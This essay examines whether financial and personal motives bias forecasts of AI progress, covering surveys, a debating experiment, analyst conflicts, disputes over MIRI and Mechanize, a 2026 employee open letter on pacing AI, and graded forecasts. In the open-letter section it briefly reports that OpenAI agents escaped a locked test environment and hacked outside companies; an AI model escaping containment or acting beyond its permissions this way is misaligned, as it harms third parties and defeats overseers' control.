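Leaders with similar stakes make different forecasts, which suggests that profit isn't the main cause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years, possibly nearer five, which is much slower than Musk's forecast. Leaders' forecasts also differ from those of ordinary staff in their industry, many of whom would gain from rapid progress too. Perhaps leaders exaggerate because their public statements move investors, while survey answers don't. Or perhaps starting or running such a company takes unusual faith in AI.

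Older surveys don't show a consistent link between having a stake in AI and expecting faster progress either. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found that as of 2015, researchers who worked specifically on AGI seemed to expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years, and the least optimistic by at least 60. Working on AGI might have made them optimistic, but few people would choose to work on it if they thought it was a century away. Futurists, who write about the future without necessarily building anything, were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers.

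*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) found that experts expected slower progress than non-experts did, even though the experts' field stood to gain from excitement about AI. AI experts gave a 50% chance that a computer could do most human jobs by 2061, and robotics experts by 2065. Non-experts expected this several decades sooner. Since then, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, every group of forecasters it reviewed has moved its estimates earlier, whether or not the group profits from AI.

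### People who argued themselves into it

None of these surveys assigned stakes at random, but debating competitions come close. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters at four international tournaments, where organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Debaters learned their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and then privately estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a debate on free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British survey respondents saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen border-free area.

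The two sides held the same beliefs before the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by seven percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that would help it. Debaters also gave their side of the motion a better chance of winning in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference, and the gap between the sides was six points. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly a fifth of the average effect in laboratory studies.

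Debaters could win money for accurate answers, but increasing the prize from €5 to €50 didn't clearly reduce the bias. Listening to the other side for an hour didn't remove it. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the bias to people spending more effort finding arguments for their own side as they prepare, then forgetting to allow for that when they judge which side is stronger. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts, but not about their side's chances.

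An executive who spends years explaining to investors why AI will soon transform the economy has much longer to persuade himself than a debater has. On the other hand, the seven-point gap is between two opposing sides, and the tournament judges' own answers fell between them, so each side had moved only part of that distance from a neutral position. Debaters also weren't allowed to research the topic, whereas people at AI companies see new evidence every day. The study shows convincingly that having to argue for a claim can change what people believe, but it can't show how much this affects forecasts of AI.

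### Drug companies and share analysts

Studies of drugs and medical devices favour the product more often when the company that makes it sponsors them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared sponsored studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval: 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 other studies favoured a product, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones to do so. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their own results less often.

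The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks for bias, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Their more favorable results must come from something these checks miss. A company might compare its drug with a weak rival, or mostly pay to test drugs it already has good reason to think will work.

AI companies also test their own products and decide which results to publish, so readers should expect those results to be somewhat biased in the products' favor. The parallel is weaker for forecasts, because Cochrane compared published studies rather than researchers' private beliefs. A sponsor who knew exactly how good its product was could still produce a biased study.

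Share analysts are a closer match because they forecast for a living, and some work for banks that earn fees from the companies they assess. Lin and McNichols (1998) found that analysts at banks that had helped a company sell its shares made significantly more favourable growth forecasts and recommendations than independent analysts did. But *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality* (Agrawal and Chen, 2012) found no apparent relation between bias in quarterly earnings forecasts and the size of the conflict of interest. Quarterly forecasts can be checked within months, while errors in long-term growth forecasts may not show for years. If AI works the same way, a financial stake in it should distort predictions about AGI in the 2030s more than predictions about next year's models.

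Like optimism about AI, the analysts' optimism has several possible causes. Kolasinski and Kothari's *Investment Banking and Analyst Objectivity* says earlier studies couldn't tell whether companies were in effect bribing analysts with the promise of fees or whether something else explained the pattern. One innocent explanation is that companies choose banks whose analysts already admire them. Later research counts against that, since it found that favourable recommendations didn't improve a bank's chances of winning the business.

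Finance researchers have also found a way to tell insincere analysts from mistaken ones. An analyst who truly overrates a company should be too positive in everything she writes about it. But analysts with a conflict of interest gave more positive recommendations than independent analysts and less positive forecasts of annual earnings, so they seem more likely to have been promoting the stocks than deceiving themselves.

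### What insiders do when they aren't selling

The same comparison is possible in AI wherever people with a stake speak to different audiences. The industry panellists had no customers to impress when they answered the institute's questions, and their forecasts were similar to those of academics. If their bosses are equally moderate in private, the bosses' public forecasts are strategic, but the survey can't show this because it didn't include the bosses.

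As described earlier, Anthropic's public assessment of how much AI had sped up its progress was more modest than its employees' estimates of their own output. This is a rare comparison within one company, though it concerns AI's present usefulness rather than its future. A company trying to create hype would have advertised the employees' estimates. However, the two assessments aren't directly comparable, and a company has reasons to sound sober in a safety report that don't apply when it is raising money. Some insiders even warn that their own products could be catastrophic, which is hard to explain as ordinary marketing, though fear may also benefit their companies.

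How insiders invest their own money is a good test of whether they are lying, but it reveals little about whether their stake has misled them. In a laboratory experiment by Schwardmann and colleagues, people who earned a commission for recommending a particular investment were 17 percentage points more likely than people without a commission to choose it for themselves. AI executives who buy shares in their own companies probably believe what they say about them, but making those claims may have helped persuade them.

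Share sales are just as hard to interpret. An engineer with nearly all her wealth in one AI company might sell half her shares to buy a house while still expecting AGI in three years. If she keeps the shares, it may be because she has had no opportunity to sell.

Knowing whether someone became optimistic about AI before or after they had a financial stake in it can be more informative than knowing the size of the stake. Karpathy was amazed by coding agents before he joined Anthropic, so his new job can't have caused the amazement. He seems more like a believer who joined the industry than someone whose salary changed his mind, although he may already have been talking to Anthropic when he formed that view.

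## Are fear of AI and disbelief in it motivated too?

People who don't profit from AI can also have a stake in it. A translator who fears for her job has a motive to believe AI works badly, and the head of a charity that warns about AI may lose donors if the danger turns out to be small. Either could reason towards the convenient answer, as a shareholder could.

### Professors, writers and artists

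In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues at Boston University argue that many intellectuals and artists accept weak arguments against AI because AI threatens their work and status. They think anxious and angry people use whatever argument is at hand, and writers win attention by supplying it. Often the argument is accurate but incomplete. For example, a critic may describe how chatbots spread disinformation without asking whether chatbots are more accurate than the sources people would otherwise use. People whose own jobs are safe may also oppose AI to show loyalty to their social group.

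One argument they consider weak is that using a chatbot seriously harms the environment. By their figures, a year of heavy use emits about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes a year, roughly 1,300 times as much. They are more concerned that the industry's total impact could double or triple in five years. Readers can check these figures without knowing how the critics earn their living.

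The essay offers a plausible explanation for bad arguments, but it doesn't measure whether threatened people accept more of them than equally informed people who feel safe. Programmers don't fit the theory well, because AI threatens their jobs too, yet most of those Stack Overflow surveyed in 2025 used it or planned to.

Critics can also reply that AI's harms and failures are real no matter who points them out. Chatbots have invented legal cases and scientific papers, and professors may notice such problems sooner than other people because they mark students' essays. Kumar and colleagues accept that experience may sharpen critics' judgement as well as distort it. They also think some criticisms, including the loss of skills and the risk of mass unemployment, deserve more attention. A sceptic who hated AI would have been right to tell the developers in METR's early 2025 study that it was slowing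 them down.

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who began working with neural networks in 1989, argued in a guest essay for VentureBeat in late 2025 that talk of a bubble and of stalled progress was collective denial, the first stage of grief at the prospect that humans will lose their intellectual supremacy. As evidence that AI wasn't stalling, he cited its improvement over the previous five years and surveys in which 85% of organisations had increased their spending on AI and 20% already got tangible value from it. But the spending shows only what executives expect, and people who talk of a bubble think those expectations are inflated. They could also argue that 20% is a small share.

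Even where the doubters were wrong, the reason may be inexperience with AI rather than grief. Rosenberg himself says that casual users judged OpenAI's GPT-5 by its surface flaws. They may have seen little of what it could do. Karpathy gives the same explanation for why light users are less impressed.

Some experimental evidence suggests that threatened people err towards disbelief. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, people were worse at recognising a pattern when it meant they might get a shock. Those participants could do nothing to prevent the shock, though. An illustrator who takes AI seriously can learn another trade or campaign for new laws, so she may have more to lose from denial.

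Piper (2025) reviewed predictions for 2025 in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* and concluded that hating AI makes people very bad at predicting it, because they assume that something they dislike must also be incompetent or useless. She also criticises the comfortable, more moderate forecast that AI will make everyone richer without much disruption, which people who like technology may believe for equally poor reasons.

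### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in a 2014 paper. In one experiment, Americans read a scientific forecast of global warming and a policy for dealing with it. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the policy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats' answers didn't depend on the policy. But in another experiment, people who favoured strict gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

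The forecast was the same in both versions, so the policy must have caused the difference. Wishful thinking is the obvious explanation, though a Republican who distrusts environmental campaigners might also have taken the mention of regulation as a clue that the forecast came from them.

Solution aversion could affect beliefs about AI in either direction. If the proposed remedy is a government veto over new models, someone who opposes government control of industry may find the dangers of AI harder to believe, while someone who already wants to restrain technology companies may find them easier to believe. To test this, researchers could give everyone the same account of an AI system breaking into a company and vary only whether the proposed remedy was a veto or better security software.

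### Does anyone depend on alarm?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. In an online dispute, a reader accused the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on advancing AI, of dismissing this danger because they stood to profit. Another participant replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, since it paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and its donations would probably dry up if they announced that extinction was very unlikely.

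Their defenders asked what the two men could earn elsewhere. One said a researcher on OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team started on $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could return to that work. A successful Mechanize, by contrast, would probably make one of its founders a billionaire.

Comparing salaries this way makes sense because the strength of a financial motive depends on how much more people earn by keeping an opinion than they would by giving it up. Soares might earn about as much, or even more, if he changed his mind. Yudkowsky's case is less clear because he is mainly a writer and public advocate. One participant thought an endorsement from the two of them would be worth billions of dollars to an AI company, and another called that close to nonsense.

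Yudkowsky said that someone gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind. He had also changed MIRI's mission twice without losing his job. He first planned to build AI as fast as possible, but in 2001 he decided that making it safe might need separate work. In the early 2020s he concluded that the technical work would not be finished in time and turned to warning the public. But he became more alarmed both times, so these changes don't show that he could become less alarmed and keep his donors.

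A founder of Mechanize offered a similar defence. He had published his doubts about AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start the company. As in Karpathy's case, the timing suggests that money didn't create his opinion, though it may now make that opinion harder to give up. He also argued that friends and colleagues influence people's views much more than money does, in which case we learn little about either side by comparing salaries.

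Another participant pointed out that both sides have a financial reason to believe AI is important. If progress stopped for 30 years, MIRI would lose donors and Mechanize would lose investors. Their financial motives therefore conflict over how dangerous AI is, but both favour optimism about AI progress.

### One request and many supposed motives

Similar accusations followed when AI companies' own employees raised the alarm. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of several leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that automating AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They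 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that work, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

The letter soon had more than 1,100 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In an early count in Mowshowitz (2026), *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They included several of the companies' chief scientists, but we can't tell from the letter what a typical employee believes.

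In November Dario Amodei, who had signed it, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and limits on the speed of development. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

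David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He argues that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If complying with the law cost every AI company $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would lose 0.02% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would lose half. In September Sacks had told the companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him accusing them of seeking a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

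The law's effect on start-ups would depend mostly on which companies it covered, which readers could check in a bill. Amodei describes his proposals as legislation for "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced systems, so it might exempt the small custom models that Sacks says it would burden. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules. A company that wanted only protection would have good reason to ask for the opposite. Even so, rules proposed out of sincere fear can favour large companies.

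Other people saw different motives in the companies' warnings. VandeHei and Allen took them as a plain admission that AI's builders don't trust themselves or each other. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted that interpretation and added that perhaps the companies just wanted to block new competitors. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called "existential risk" Anthropic's marketing department, suggesting that the company uses warnings of extinction to sell its products. Soares, however, complained that the employees' letter played down the danger, and objected to its talk of realising AI's potential when AI also has the potential to kill everyone.

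Amodei has made such accusations himself. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he criticised people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way" and said some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024.

Behaviour can help decide between these explanations. A company that warned of disaster only for publicity would have little reason to slow down, but VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. That is some evidence of sincerity, although a company in the lead can probably wait six weeks without losing its position. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public.

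The best evidence against the marketing theory is that many people who don't work for AI companies are worried too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed.

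This evidence is less useful against the charge of regulatory capture, because people who sincerely fear AI may still prefer the remedy that suits their company. People can also want regulation while distrusting the companies that ask for it, as Noah (2026) does in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*.

### Sounding respectable

Forecasters may also have personal motives unrelated to money. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, published a forecast known as "bio anchors". She used biological benchmarks such as the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and then estimated when that much would become affordable. Her middle estimate was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

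A critic later suggested that social pressure had largely determined her answer before she did the calculation. He argued that a date in the 2050s sounded respectable in 2020, and that if one assumption had produced an earlier date, she would have adjusted others to compensate, though he didn't accuse her of deceiving anyone. As evidence, he cited that her estimate later moved in the same direction as the opinions around her, and that she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

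A defender replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose the assumption that turned out to matter most, how quickly researchers learn to get the same results from less computation, because only one study of that question existed. She rounded its estimate towards slower progress, but rounding the other way would still have given a date he considers much too late. The critic answered that she had changed about five assumptions in her revision, so she must have had some choice.

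Room to adjust a forecast makes bias possible but doesn't show that it happened. Forecasters who read the same research and talk to one another will often change their minds together, even if nobody fears looking foolish. The critic conceded that his theory was worryingly hard to disprove.

### Living to see it

One reader of that exchange had previously suspected the opposite bias, that people who long to see advanced AI might persuade themselves it will arrive in their lifetimes. The writer Kevin Kelly called a strong version of this the Maes–Garreau law, which says that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just before they die.

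The law is precise enough to test. If a forecaster is *a* years old and expects to live to *L*, she should predict AI in about *L* − *a* years. If they both expect to live to 80, a 30-year-old would say 50 years and a 60-year-old would say 20.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) by comparing forecasters' dates for human-level AI with the dates when they could expect to die. Only 12 forecasts, or 22%, were within five years before or after the expected death. If the differences had been spread evenly over 50 years, 20% would have fallen in a ten-year window, so 22% is little evidence for the law. More noticeably, over a third of forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

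Their result doesn't rule out a weaker wish to see AI in one's lifetime. A 35-year-old who says "20 years" will probably live to see it, whether or not she cares about that. Forecasters over 70 are a better test, because they may not live for the 20 years that forecasters usually predict. The lifetime theory explains very little about forecasts of AGI in the early 2030s, since most adults of any age can expect to live that long.

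### What an accusation of motive can establish

Kumar and colleagues say that pointing out the critics' motives doesn't refute their arguments. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. But motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something.

Suppose Lena thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then an employee of the company that built it warns her that it is. How much she should change her mind depends on *p*, the probability that the employee would give the warning if the system were dangerous, and *q*, the probability that the employee would give it if the system were safe. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is 0.2*p* / (0.2*p* + 0.8*q*).

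| The employee's motive to warn | *p* | *q* | Lena's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Some | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| So strong that the danger makes no difference | 90% | 90% | 20% |

With the strongest motive in the table, the warning is no evidence either way, so Lena is back at the 20% she started with. The motive gives her no reason to think that the system is safe. People who go from "they would say that anyway" to "so it isn't true" mistake a motive for evidence against the claim, whether they are dismissing a sales pitch or a warning of extinction.

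If the employee also shows Lena a recording of the system breaking into a bank, and she can verify it, her conclusion depends less on his honesty. His motive still matters because he may have shown her the only alarming recording out of a thousand. She would need to know how he chose it.

Outsiders can't verify much of what AI companies say, because the companies don't release their strongest models or most of their internal test results. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Evaluators could then check some claims that the public now has to take on trust. But people would have to trust the evaluators, and Constantin reports that Sacks has already questioned METR's independence.

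## Whose forecasts of AI progress have proved right?

Since 2021, most groups of forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, including people with little to gain from either answer. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, have mostly expected too much too soon. But the record covers test scores much better than jobs or profits, and a forecaster can be right without having good reasons.

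### Two ways to score a forecast

Signed error, the forecast minus the outcome, suits questions whose answer is a number. In August 2021, a group of paid forecasters predicted that the best AI would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 30 June 2022. The best AI scored 50.3% by then. The forecasters' signed error was 12.7 − 50.3 = −37.6 percentage points, and the minus sign means they expected too little progress. For forecasts of a date, the error must be the outcome minus the forecast, so that a negative error still means the forecaster expected too little progress.

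Forecasts on yes-or-no questions can be graded with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did so in July 2025, so the forecast scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. If AI had failed, the forecast would have scored 0.0005.

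One bad score is weak evidence, so it is better to judge forecasters by their average score over many questions. The Brier score also doesn't show whether a forecaster was too optimistic or too pessimistic. Giving a 90% chance to a breakthrough that never comes earns the same bad score as giving a 10% chance to one that does.

### Test scores

The MATH forecast came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Its forecasters also underestimated AI on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and on a test of video recognition. They overestimated AI only at recognising pictures altered to fool it.

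The largest of these errors depended on one model's release date. The model scored 50.3%, when the previous record was about 7%, and came out on 30 June, the last day that counted. If its developers had waited until July, the forecasters' error would have been about +6 points instead of −38.

Steinhardt entered the contest himself in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranks his own forecasts about level with those of the public forecasting site Metaculus, followed in order by AI experts from a separate 2022 tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. He was judging his own work, and he had to compare the tournament's forecasts with newer forecasts instead of results because they were for 2024 rather than 2023.

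*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from this contest that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year. But Steinhardt says he based his low opinion of experts in the first year on hallway conversations, whereas in the second year they made formal predictions with a little money at stake, so they may simply have taken more care. One person who entered both competitions also reported skipping the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. If others with inside knowledge did the same, the crowd's forecast left out some of the best-informed people.

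In the separate tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions between June and October 2022 and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

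| AI's result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts presumably had more of a stake in AI than the superforecasters, and they were less wrong about it. But they did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts' forecasts for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were also less accurate. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture, so their better AI forecasts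 may not be entirely due to knowledge. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

A later survey drew people whom critics might suspect of hopium. The website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through X and its own newsletter, and asked them what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The forecasts and results appear below, with those from the first year of Steinhardt's contest.

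| Forecasters | Test | Forecast | Result | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, for June 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
| | MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |
| | Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |
| AI Digest, for end of 2025 | Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | −20.0 |
| | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
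| | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |

On a fifth test, of machine-learning research, the AI Digest group was almost exactly right, but it was lucky with the timing. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) says the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and partway through, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath when the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already above the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement.

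Even so, these enthusiasts did better on FrontierMath than the institute's expert panel, which had seven more months of evidence. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel's members, predicted in August 2025 as part of the panel that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026. AI had passed that score by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it had reached 94%.

The panel made a similar mistake about programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hard problems of a test called LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd puts the best AI's score at 53% by the end of 2025, with five years still to go.

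In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what length of software task, measured by the time a human would need, AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The year isn't over, but in October Todd judged that his own prediction of six hours was on track. If he is right, all three groups' forecasts were too low again.

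### Mathematics

Forecasters made some of their worst errors about mathematical research. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

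The expert panel seems to have done better. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) dates those answers to August and September 2025, about a year before it happened. The forecast gets a respectable Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, but that doesn't reflect how early the event came, since the score would have been the same had it happened in December 2039. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86, and he calls his estimate "woefully off".

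He was wrong partly because he expected a gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and research that needs a new idea. Ajeya Cotra was also too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she says she decided within months that this was wrong, but on a closer look the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

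Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee these results. Todd notes that when Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but if enough people make bold predictions, some will come true, and we remember those.

Most of the forecasts that researchers have given AI Impacts can't be scored yet because their dates are still in the future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Together they gave a 10% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which is 13 years earlier than the 50% date in the previous year's survey. But when asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they put the 50% date at 2116. The 69-year gap between the two wordings will make it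 hard to say which forecast the researchers really held. They also gave at least an even chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website by 2028. That forecast looks likely to prove right, since agents can now finish programming jobs lasting several hours.

### Company leaders and their deadlines

Company leaders can look foolish or wise depending on which of their predictions are quoted. A fairer method is to take someone else's list and count every settled prediction on it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had verdicts by 4 September 2026.

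| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Came true | Happened in July 2025 |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Missed | Late at AI companies, unclear elsewhere |
| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed | Late, at least in programming |
| Elon Musk: AI is smarter than any human | 2025 | Missed | Still false in general |
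| Geoffrey Hinton: radiologists are obsolete | 2021 | Missed | Still false |

Excluding Hinton, who is a researcher, leaves three predictions by company leaders, all of which missed. Todd judges company leaders much less harshly. He reckons you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. The two verdicts are compatible. A prediction that comes true a few months late gets the same mark in the ledger as one that never comes true, and the ledger's predictions were deliberately chosen as the "loudest", so they are probably bolder than most.

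Whether Amodei's prediction proved right depends on how it is graded. In early 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. By that autumn, AI was not writing 90% of the world's code. He later defended the prediction by pointing to Anthropic, and a critic objected that he hadn't originally limited it to one company. Around the end of 2025, however, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent reported that it had written all of his code for a month, and by March 2026 Karpathy was saying much the same. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that Amodei has an incentive to suggest both that his prediction came true and that progress is fast. It adds that people often misquote his twelve-month prediction, which was only about what "may" happen.

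People outside the AI companies can also expect progress to be faster than it is. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they put it at about 75%, which meant that progress predicted to take twelve months was taking about sixteen. They were grading their own forecasts, and the result depends on the method, since their median over individual predictions was 84%. One version of the scenario ends badly for humanity, so it is hard to attribute its writers' error to hope.

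### A sceptic's forecast, line by line

Sceptics' forecasts should be graded the same way, on every checkable claim and not just the most embarrassing one. *A Bear Case*, an online essay from early 2025, is a good subject because it contains many predictions and was written by someone who followed AI closely. It argued that no known method of improving language models would lead to AGI.

The essay's predictions about capabilities have mostly failed. It said that each new GPT model would bring only subtle improvements, that letting models reason for longer probably wouldn't lead to AI solving mathematics, and that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. The mathematical results of 2026 contradict this. The essay did warn that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of its forecast might be invalid.

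Strangely, the essayist was too optimistic about FrontierMath, mostly expecting AI to beat the test by the end of 2025, when the best score was still about 41%. The essayist also underestimated what beating it would mean.

Its prediction that AI would replace workers on a surprisingly limited scale has held up better, since there has been no large effect on employment so far. Its main claim, that today's methods won't produce AGI and that AGI probably won't arrive before 2030, remains open.

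The essay also accused some people of fooling themselves because they "desperately, desperately want" language models to be a bigger deal than they are. A reader replied that more people desperately want them to be a smaller deal. The essayist, who expected AGI to kill everyone within a year of its arrival, was arguably one of them, and admitted to nagging doubts about whether the essay was itself a retreat from the evidence. If motivated belief did cause the essay's mistake about mathematics, acknowledging the risk didn't prevent it.

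Other sceptics were right when they wrote, but their claims soon became outdated. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says this was probably true at the time but that AI is now close to matching them. He says he changed his mind partly because of AI's success with open mathematical problems. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the new opinion. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had already reported in July that several models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

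### Money and jobs

A forecaster can underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate its effects. The AI Digest group, whose members were immersed in AI, came close on most test scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern. It expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

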